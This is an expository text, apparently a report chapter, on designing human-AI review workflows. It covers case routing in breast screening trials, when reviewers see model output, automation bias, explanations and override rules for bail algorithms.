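Reviewing a small random sample of cleared cases is an inexpensive way to check whether the scores understate the risk. Reviewing 500 of the 10,000 costs 250 units. The reviewers would find about two true cases if the scores were right and eight or nine if the risk were 2%. They would also falsely flag about 25, so the service would need follow-up tests to tell which risk was correct. The review also can't reveal cancers that people are unable to see.

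### Referring only the uncertain mammograms

Mammography offers the best evidence on routing, because researchers can hold the model fixed and vary the workflow around it. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated the two-threshold design on past examinations from the German screening programme. They trained a model on data from six sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two others. They compared the results with the original decision of a single radiologist, made before any consensus conference.

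On its own, the model had lower sensitivity than the radiologists (84.6% against 87.2%), and its specificity was 2.0 percentage points lower. The researchers then let the model decide only the examinations with very low or very high scores and used the radiologist's decision for the rest. Sensitivity rose to 89.8%, and specificity was 1.0 percentage point above the radiologists'. The model correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a reader.

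Although the model was inferior to the radiologists overall, it improved the result because its errors were concentrated in the middle of its score range. The workflow used it only at the extremes, where it was more accurate than they were. The result also depended on the thresholds. One setting cleared 74% of examinations, with a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 95.9%. Another cleared 45%, with a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 91.0%. Changing only the thresholds therefore shifted sensitivity by 6.5 points, more than twice the gap between the model and the radiologists.

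These conditions are optimistic in some ways. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output, and that their decisions on the remaining cases would stay the same once the easy ones were removed. Double reading had found all the cancers in the data, so cancers that both radiologists missed could not affect the results for any workflow. Vara, which developed the model, funded the study. When Eisemann and colleagues later studied Vara's software in live screening, radiologists still read every image.

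*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of what automatic clearing would miss. It covers 13,896 examinations, deliberately chosen to include many cancers, which a model scored from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 5 made up 54% of the examinations and included 15 of the 949 cancers (1.6%) that radiologists had found at screening. They also included 74 of the 305 interval cancers. Two radiologists had already cleared those 74 examinations, so clearing them automatically would not have reduced the number of cancers found at screening. But a service that clears these scores automatically could not catch such cancers in future by training its readers better.

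Other models and thresholds miss more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies, including a Swedish simulation in which AI cleared the lowest-scoring half of examinations and two radiologists read the rest. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 3.60% to 2.81%. The service would save roughly 2,400 readings for each additional cancer missed. The worked example treats one miss as equal to 200 reviews, so by that standard the saving far outweighs the loss. Many screening programmes would not accept that exchange. The decision depends heavily on how many reviews a service considers equal to one miss, which services rarely state.

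### One model in seventeen workflows

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared several workflows using the same model on the same examinations. According to figures that Sossavi and colleagues collected, two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.93% of the women. One radiologist and the model found 4.70 and recalled 2.80%. Two radiologists and the model found 4.84 and recalled 3.1%. The model alone would have found 4.43 and recalled 1.55%. Two radiologists and the model therefore found 0.41 more cancers per 1,000 women than the model alone would have, or about 9% more, but recalled twice as many women.

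de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, took this approach further in a British study called GEMINI. It included 10,889 women who attended routine screening in the Aberdeen region in 2023, and it assessed one commercial model, Mia, in 17 workflows that the researchers had specified beforehand. Every woman received ordinary double reading, with a third reader to settle disagreements, and none of these readers saw the model's output. Only one of the 17 workflows ran live from start to finish. The researchers worked out the others wholly or partly by simulation, using the recorded decisions of the readers and the model.

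In the live workflow, if double reading had cleared a woman but the model recommended recall, two or three senior readers did an additional read with the suspect regions marked. They reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine reading had detected.

In a simulated workflow called triage of negatives, the model replaced the second reader when both the first reader and the model cleared a woman. If either recommended recall, the second reader still read the examination. The study's primary workflow combined this triage with the additional read.

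| Workflow | Cancers found, compared with double reading | Recalls | Human readings | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional read | 11 more | +11.3% | +6% | Live |
| Additional read, higher threshold | 10 more | +9.3% | +4% | Simulated |
| Triage of negatives | None lost | −12.2% | −37% | Simulated |
| Triage whenever the model and first reader agree | 1 lost | −5.8% | −44% | Simulated |
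| Triage of negatives plus additional read | 11 more | −0.8% | −31% | Part live, part simulated |

The combined workflow shows why routing can improve several measures at once. The additional read increases recalls because women who were cleared can still be flagged. Triage of negatives reduces recalls because a second reader can no longer flag a case that neither the first reader nor the model found suspicious. In this sample, none of the suspicions removed this way turned out to be cancer. The two effects on recalls almost cancel out, while the workflow still detects the extra cancers and keeps most of the saving in readings. The 31% saving assumes that one person does each additional review, and it falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three.

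The cost rule can also be used to compare the two thresholds for the additional read. Lowering the threshold found one more cancer but added 449 reviews and nine false alarms. With the costs in the worked example, the added reviews and false alarms total about 270 units, while a missed cancer counts as 100, so the higher threshold would be the better choice. A service that sets the cost of a missed cancer above about 270 units would choose the lower threshold.

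Senior readers dismissed 96% of the model's additional flags, often within 30 seconds. In over half of those dismissals, earlier mammograms showed that the suspect region had not changed. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the model would be more useful if it could compare earlier images. This would also improve the workflow, since fewer needless flags would greatly reduce the work of the additional read.

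Triage lost no cancers in the simulation, which is encouraging, but the sample included only 106, so the true loss could be almost 3% of the cancers that routine reading finds. Follow-up for interval cancers is not yet available. The simulation also assumes that the first reader would behave the same after learning that no colleague would check most of the all-clears. The model left about a tenth of the examinations sent to it unread because they fell outside its intended use, so the gains across a whole service would be smaller.

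Across the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, triage designs found about as many cancers as conventional reading and reduced recalls by 11% (95% confidence interval 4% to 18%). Workflows in which a model replaced one reader also found about as many cancers, but their effect on recalls was unclear, with estimates ranging from a 10% fall to a 39% rise. Replacing a reader may save less work than it seems to, because someone else must settle each disagreement between the model and the remaining radiologist. Most of these results come from simulations on past data.

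### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested routing in real screening, where it affected women's care. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each of these examinations, and a second also read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw marks on suspicious regions only for scores of 8 and above. They were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms.

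An interim analysis of 80,033 women, which Sánchez summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For the whole trial, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0, with a 44% lower reading workload in the AI group. It describes most of the additional cancers as small, invasive and not spread to the lymph nodes.

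Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some of them would never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are a better test because they include the ones that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It did not show that interval cancers became less common, although the AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer large or locally advanced ones (38 against 48).

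Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If detection had stayed at 5.0 per 1,000 and only interval cancers had fallen, sensitivity would have risen by about two points. The rest of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and its value depends on how many of them would have become dangerous.

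The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that a service can remove the second reader from most examinations without making screening worse. Unlike the simulations, it reflects how radiologists behave when they know they are reading alone. However, the trial both moved readers to risky cases and showed them the software's marks, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. In a later Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. This suggests that, under MASAI's rule, an upgrade would send two readers more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of those they now miss. The paper also reports that several models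 perform almost identically on Norwegian data, each with a probability of about 0.92 or 0.93 of scoring a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy examination. It concludes that accuracy may be near a ceiling and that the remaining challenge may be how to combine models with radiologists.

### Sending each case to the person or the model

MASAI's radiologists saw the model's marks on the riskiest examinations. An experiment on chest X-rays gives reason to doubt that this kind of help is generally useful. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past cases with or without a model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing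 the clinical history, which the model lacked, did improve them.

The average combines opposite effects. Predictions helped when the model was confident and hurt when it was uncertain, which is when a service with two thresholds would call in a radiologist. The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray, so they partly counted it twice. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

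Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the cheapest way to handle each case, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the model should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists take on more cases, up to about 51%. They should handle most of those without seeing the model's prediction, so few cases should go to both. This result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. Without those mistakes, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with the model's help. The participants had not used the model for long, and the study measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists rather than confirmed diagnoses.

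The same pattern appeared when members of the public checked facts. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measures how accurate people are at each model score rather than assuming a fixed reviewer error rate. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged whether statements were true after seeing a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the model put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the model. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model rated it certain to be true than when it put the probability at 50%.

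The researchers set thresholds from these curves and tested the resulting workflows on new participants. People working alone were right 68.9% of the time, and those who saw the model's probability for every statement were right 72.3% of the time. The model alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. When the model decided the high-confidence cases and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9% if people saw the model's probability and 74.7% if they did not. Referring only the uncertain cases to people was therefore 2.6 points more accurate than having them judge every statement with the probability shown, but showing the probability on referred cases added only 0.2 points.

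Selective routing also loses value as models improve. The paper estimates that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best workflow would still refer some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. Fact-checking from public sources may be an extreme case, because a model with web access can find nearly everything a person can. By contrast, a doctor who has spoken to the patient usually knows something the model doesn't.

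The mammography results fit this argument fairly well. In ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI, the initial readers worked without seeing the model's output, and the workflow combined their decisions with the model's afterwards. GEMINI's senior readers saw the model's marks, but only after two colleagues had judged the case without them. The argument conflicts more directly with rules that require a person to examine every case. Under MASAI's rule, a radiologist still reads the examinations with the lowest scores, which the cost rule would often clear automatically. That reading takes time, but it also protects against miscalibrated scores, a risk that these experiments do not quantify.

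### Methods that learn when to refer

Two thresholds on a trained model's score are the simplest form of an older idea. Muric and Minton trace this idea from classifiers with a "reject option", which can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, to methods called learning to defer. These methods train the model and the referral rule together, using examples of people's decisions as well as the right answers. The model can then focus on cases that people get wrong and refer the cases they handle well. Some versions also choose among reviewers with different strengths. All these methods need records of how people decided many cases with known answers, and their advantage may fade when the staff or the mix of cases changes.

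More recent methods try to guarantee a limit on errors. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a system in which the user sets the highest acceptable error rate in advance. For each new case, CARE corrects the model's prediction using past human decisions on similar cases. It then compares its confidence with a threshold calculated from earlier reviewed cases. Because those cases are not a random selection, it gives more weight to the relevant ones. If the confidence is too low, a person decides. CARE also refers some cases to a person mainly because the answer will be informative, and it uses every human decision to improve its corrections and update the threshold.

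On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the underlying model, which makes it more robust than a rule that relies on the model's own probabilities. But it assumes that new cases come from the same population as old ones and that the human reviewer is always right. If reviewers miss 15% of cancers, the rate of wrong diagnoses can exceed the guaranteed limit, because that limit applies only to disagreement with the reviewers.

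Even with perfect reviewers, an overall error limit would be a poor safeguard in screening. Where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, software that cleared everyone would meet a 1% limit. A screening service would need a separate limit on the share of cancers missed, and would have to measure that share using interval cancers as well as its own readers' decisions.

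## Choosing when reviewers see the output and how it is shown

When a case goes to a human reviewer, the designer still has to decide when the reviewer sees the model's output. It can appear before the reviewer opens the case, alongside the case (for example, as marks on an X-ray), or only after the reviewer has made an independent first judgement.

| Order | What it should gain | What it may cost |
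|---|---|---|
| Output first | The reviewer spends less time on easy cases and considers possibilities they might have overlooked | The reviewer looks less carefully at whatever the model clears |
| Output alongside the case | The reviewer weighs all the evidence in one pass | Marks draw the eye away from the rest of the image, and the reviewer may start from the model's answer |
| Output after a first judgement | The reviewer examines the whole case unprompted | The case takes two steps, and the reviewer may cling to the first answer |

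Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whichever answer came first. Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the model's output should stop them from anchoring on it, but they can anchor on their own answer instead. A reviewer who never moves from that answer gains nothing from the model. Judging first may therefore lead reviewers to catch more of the model's errors but also to override more of its correct answers. Whether it helps depends on which increase is larger and how often the model is wrong.

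### The first experiments on judging first

Two experiments shaped most of the later designs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three "cognitive forcing" conditions, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision before seeing it, which they could then revise.

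When the suggestion was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of the time with a forcing design. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all the meals, accuracy was 56% with the immediate design and 57% with forcing. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer requiring a first judgement over a 30-second wait.

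In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the model's output together with the image, and the other eight recorded their answers first and could revise them after seeing the output.

The output included a percentage for each finding, with a red triangle if the percentage was 60 or more. Radiologists who saw the images and the output together reported 20% of the findings that the model rated at 55% to 59% and 48% of those it rated at 60% to 65%. Among radiologists who judged the images before seeing the output, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. The images are unlikely to change so abruptly at 60%, so the triangle must have influenced the radiologists who saw everything together. The influence was much weaker for findings that need immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists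 looked harder for those.

The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the model's. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, but they follow the same pattern as the meal experiment. Because the model was right on 94% of all findings, a small loss of accuracy on its correct outputs can outweigh a larger gain on its errors. Judging first took no extra time (both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image), but the radiologists who did so rated the model as less useful.

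### An alert that waits for the radiologist

The best evidence from live use on delaying the output comes from PRAIM, a German screening study of 461,818 women by Eisemann and colleagues. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI-supported viewer, which showed its safety-net alert only after the radiologist had called the scan unsuspicious. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer.

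The model's score was high enough for an alert in 3,959 of the AI group's examinations, but radiologists saw only 2,233 alerts. In many of the other cases, they had presumably found the suspicious region themselves, so the delay spared them an unnecessary interruption. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one in 11 of the alerts they saw ended in a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 120 reviews in GEMINI's additional read, which took place after two readers had already cleared the woman.

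After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have found some of them unaided. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never becomes dangerous. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

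### What the "normal" tag does to attention

Radiologists can see the "normal" tag before they open the case, unlike the alert. The model gave the tag to 59% of the examinations in the AI group. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read a tagged examination, 30 seconds to read one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds to read one with an alert. Some of this difference probably comes from the images, since scans that a model tags as normal are likely to be easy for people too. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so they cannot say how long radiologists would have spent on the same images without the tag.

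The study's counts give mixed evidence about whether the tag made radiologists less careful. Examinations with a "normal" prediction went to the consensus conference about as often in the AI group (5.2%) as in the control group (5.1%), so the tag does not seem to have stopped radiologists from raising suspicions. But radiologists found only 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, compared with 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

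Less careful reading could explain the shortfall of 16 cancers, but so could chance or a difference between the groups. For example, a radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination might have switched to the ordinary viewer, which had better tools for suspicious cases. If the other radiologist was also using an ordinary viewer, the cancer would have counted towards the control group.

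The tag can do little harm while the model is rarely wrong about "normal" scans. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. This estimate leaves out cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed. The danger would be greater if new equipment caused the model to tag more cancers as normal, because radiologists might go on reading those scans in 16 seconds and no alert would follow. For 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other read the images without it. A service in which both use the viewer would lose the protection of a reading made without the software.

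### What PRAIM's design leaves open

Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, sometimes after they had seen the tag. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and used their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of suspicious cases. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a gap of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues estimated a gap of 17.6% after weighting the examinations so that the two groups matched on the model's prediction and on which radiologists had read them. The same method applied to a placebo intervention gave a difference of 0.8%, which suggests that the weighting worked.

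Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for using the AI viewer, such as a radiologist being tired or unsure. The outcomes of the women whose scans triggered the 1,156 rejected alerts are also unknown. Some may have had cancers that will appear later, in which case the radiologists were too sceptical. PRAIM supports the combination of tag, alert and conference, but it cannot show that delaying the alert caused any of the gain, because it had no group in which the alert came before the radiologist's reading.

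### A failing system and doctors who changed right answers

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues compared two times for showing an AI's recommendation in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). They asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation just before each recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

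The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in tests. They had actually set its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52% and those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, the spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −2 to 27 points, although the pattern of accuracy across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judging first failed to protect people than that it harmed them.

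The accuracy of first answers in the judge-first group stayed about the same throughout the experiment, but participants' confidence in those answers fell as the system got worse. They often recorded the right answer and then changed it to match a wrong recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

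These results need not conflict with PRAIM's, because PRAIM compared radiologists with a working model to radiologists with no model, while Schlicker and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a failing model. A delayed alert can be better than no alert even if the delay itself has no benefit.

The outputs also differed. PRAIM's alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of examinations, and each prompted a second look and marked a region that the radiologist could inspect. If a radiologist accepted a false alert, the consensus conference could still dismiss it. The heart-sound system gave a recommendation on every recording, either "normal" or "abnormal", without pointing to anything a listener could check, and the participant's answer was final. PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of their alerts. If the software had begun to mark healthy tissue at random, radiologists who were just as willing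 to revise their readings might have sent many healthy women to the conference.

It is harder to explain why the veterinary radiologists almost never revised a first judgement while the heart-sound participants revised too readily. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, whereas nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience. Sánchez notes that greater experience weakens automation bias without removing it. The 96% accuracy claim may also have mattered, since a first judgement protects a decision only if the reviewer has good reason to keep it.

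### When the reviewer's answer influences the model

Language models add a complication because the reviewer's first judgement can become part of the model's input. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised. The system could also summarise where the doctor and the model disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

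Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the model's second opinion after answering, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The model alone averaged 87%. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). They also spent slightly less time on each case, 631 seconds compared with 688, although this difference could be due to chance. Among doctors who answered first, the second opinion improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

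The model's second opinion was not fully independent of the doctor's answers, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them. When it had not, its list fully overlapped with a doctor's first answers only 3% of the time. A doctor may take a favourite diagnosis on the model's list as confirmation, even though the model has partly repeated what the doctor typed.

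Designers can keep the doctor's and the model's judgements separate by running the model on the case alone, storing the result and revealing it after the doctor has answered. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes a similar approach as a hypothesis for future testing. This separation is harder in a live conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, before the doctor has a complete first judgement to record.

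### Warning the reviewer about a doubtful output

A designer can show how far to trust an output instead of delaying it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

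The trial used two cues. A general cue at the top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light gave a cue specific to the case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average of their ratings set the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above this but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. The control group saw the recommendations without either cue.

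Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the cues do not require a second step. However, the overall score combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it does not show how much more often physicians caught wrong recommendations or whether they also began to reject good ones. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the general cue from that of the traffic light.

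The gain would probably be much smaller in a service where the model is usually right. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the cues raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. With a model that errs on 6% of cases, the same effect would add about 0.9 points overall, and a few needless red lights could cancel it. The traffic light also depends on the three models flagging the right cases. Planted errors may be easier for them to detect than natural ones, especially as one of them, GPT-5.1, rated recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1.

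Earlier results suggest that a plain confidence figure is not enough. In one condition tested by Buçinca and colleagues, the screen showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and participants did no better than with an explanation alone. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier misread the model's middling probabilities. A red light may work better because it is an instruction to look again. A poorly placed cutoff could also mislead reviewers, as the red triangle at 60% shows.

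### Explanations as an aid to checking

An explanation might help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong output, or it might only make the output more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for AI output with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 (first released in 2023) as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

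The reasoning format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over the single diagnosis. The list added only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the list's top diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors are less likely to consider others.

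They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge when the model is wrong. Their data support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the single diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong outputs about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the single diagnosis. With step-by-step reasoning, they also followed 94% of right diagnoses that came with faulty explanations, slightly more than when the explanation was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, faulty explanations should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis.

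Part of the advantage of showing the reasoning may have come from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. In cases where the format did not change whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists were right 94% of the time with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. The reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases, but another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured it. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

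Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words and the single diagnosis 63. At an ordinary reading speed, the extra words take about half a minute, as long as PRAIM's radiologists typically spent on a whole examination without a tag or an alert. That extra time may be acceptable for a difficult scan, but it is hard to justify for hundreds of routine ones. A mark on the image that the reviewer can check at a glance is often a more useful explanation.

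### Choosing an order and finding out if it was wrong

The harm formula introduced earlier gives a rule for withholding the output. Let Δc be the rise in the catch rate when reviewers judge first, Δf the rise in the wrong-override rate and Δd the added cost of delay. Judging first reduces harm if:

a·m·Δc > b·(1 − m)·Δf + Δd

In the meal experiment, Δc was 19 points and Δf about 5. If all errors are equally bad and delay does no harm, judging first is better only when the model is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If an uncaught model error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the threshold falls to about 2.6%. The veterinary radiologists' results give thresholds of about 33% and 5%, but these are very uncertain because the underlying differences were small.

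Withholding the output therefore suits services where reviewers are competent without the model and a missed error would be severe. It also suits a new or recently updated model whose error rate is still unknown. Showing the output early is easier to justify when the model clearly outperforms its reviewers or is mainly used to suggest possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. A designer can also combine the two orders, as PRAIM's software does, by showing the most reliable outputs early and delaying those meant to make the reviewer reconsider.

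A service should show reviewers an uncertainty signal only if the signal separates good outputs from bad ones on the service's own cases. Suppose the service marks uncertain outputs red and the rest green. If red outputs are wrong 20% of the time and green ones 2%, the colours direct reviewers' attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. If both are wrong 6% of the time, the colours encourage reviewers to override good outputs and check bad ones less carefully. The service can test the signal on cases with known answers before showing it to reviewers.

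To find out whether judging first works, the service should store the first judgement, the model's output and the final decision. Once the true answers are known, it can count how often reviewers changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the reverse. If harmful changes outnumber helpful ones, showing the output makes decisions worse, unless the helpful changes prevent much more serious errors. If reviewers rarely change an answer even when the model was right, they are doing extra work for little benefit.

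The stored first judgements can also reveal a failing model before the true answers arrive. Suppose reviewers are right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent of the model's. They would agree with a 90%-accurate model in 70% of cases, but with a 60%-accurate model in only 55%. A manager could see that drop in the records even if no reviewer noticed anything wrong, as most of the heart-sound participants did not.

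A service that shows the output first has no such record. It can create one by hiding the output on a random sample of cases, then compare those decisions with the ones made when the output was visible. For a tag like PRAIM's "normal", the comparison would be slow, because radiologists found only about two cancers in every 10,000 such examinations in the control group. Seeding the worklist with cancer cases would give an answer sooner. If radiologists miss more of the seeded cancers when the tag is visible than when it is hidden, the tag is reducing their attention, and the service should remove it from the worklist or show it only after the first reading.

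## Deciding who may overrule the model

After seeing the output, some reviewers will disagree with it, and the service needs a rule for whose view then prevails.

### Five override rules

The same five rules are available whether a judge departs from a bail recommendation or a manager changes a stock forecast.

| Rule | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Model errors that a reviewer recognises | Wrong overrides, and different decisions in similar cases |
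| Override with a written reason | Impulsive overrides | Model errors that a reviewer suspects but finds too hard or tedious to explain |
| Override with a second signature | Wrong overrides that a colleague would spot | Model errors that stand because the colleague is busy, reluctant or mistaken |
| Override in the cautious direction only | Misses by the model, and wrong dismissals of its warnings | False alarms that nobody may dismiss |
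| No override | All wrong overrides | Every model error takes effect |

Requiring a colleague to approve overrides lowers the number of errors only if the colleague blocks more wrong overrides than right ones. In the earlier example, reviewers make 300 right overrides and 188 wrong ones in 10,000 cases. Suppose the colleague blocks 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Total errors fall from 488 to about 435. But 60 more model errors go uncorrected, so if each is ten times as bad as a wrong override, harm rises from 3,188 units to about 3,675.

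The cautious choice depends on whom the service wants to protect. In breast screening, it is usually to order another test. In bail decisions, detention may protect the public, but the defendant can lose a job as a result.

Requiring approval for overrides can also lead to overrides in mostly one direction, without anyone intending it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where pretrial officers could recommend departing from a bail algorithm's advice if a supervisor approved. The officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Supervisors presumably expect more blame for a release that ends badly than for an unnecessary detention.

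Blame may also affect overrides that need no approval. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake.

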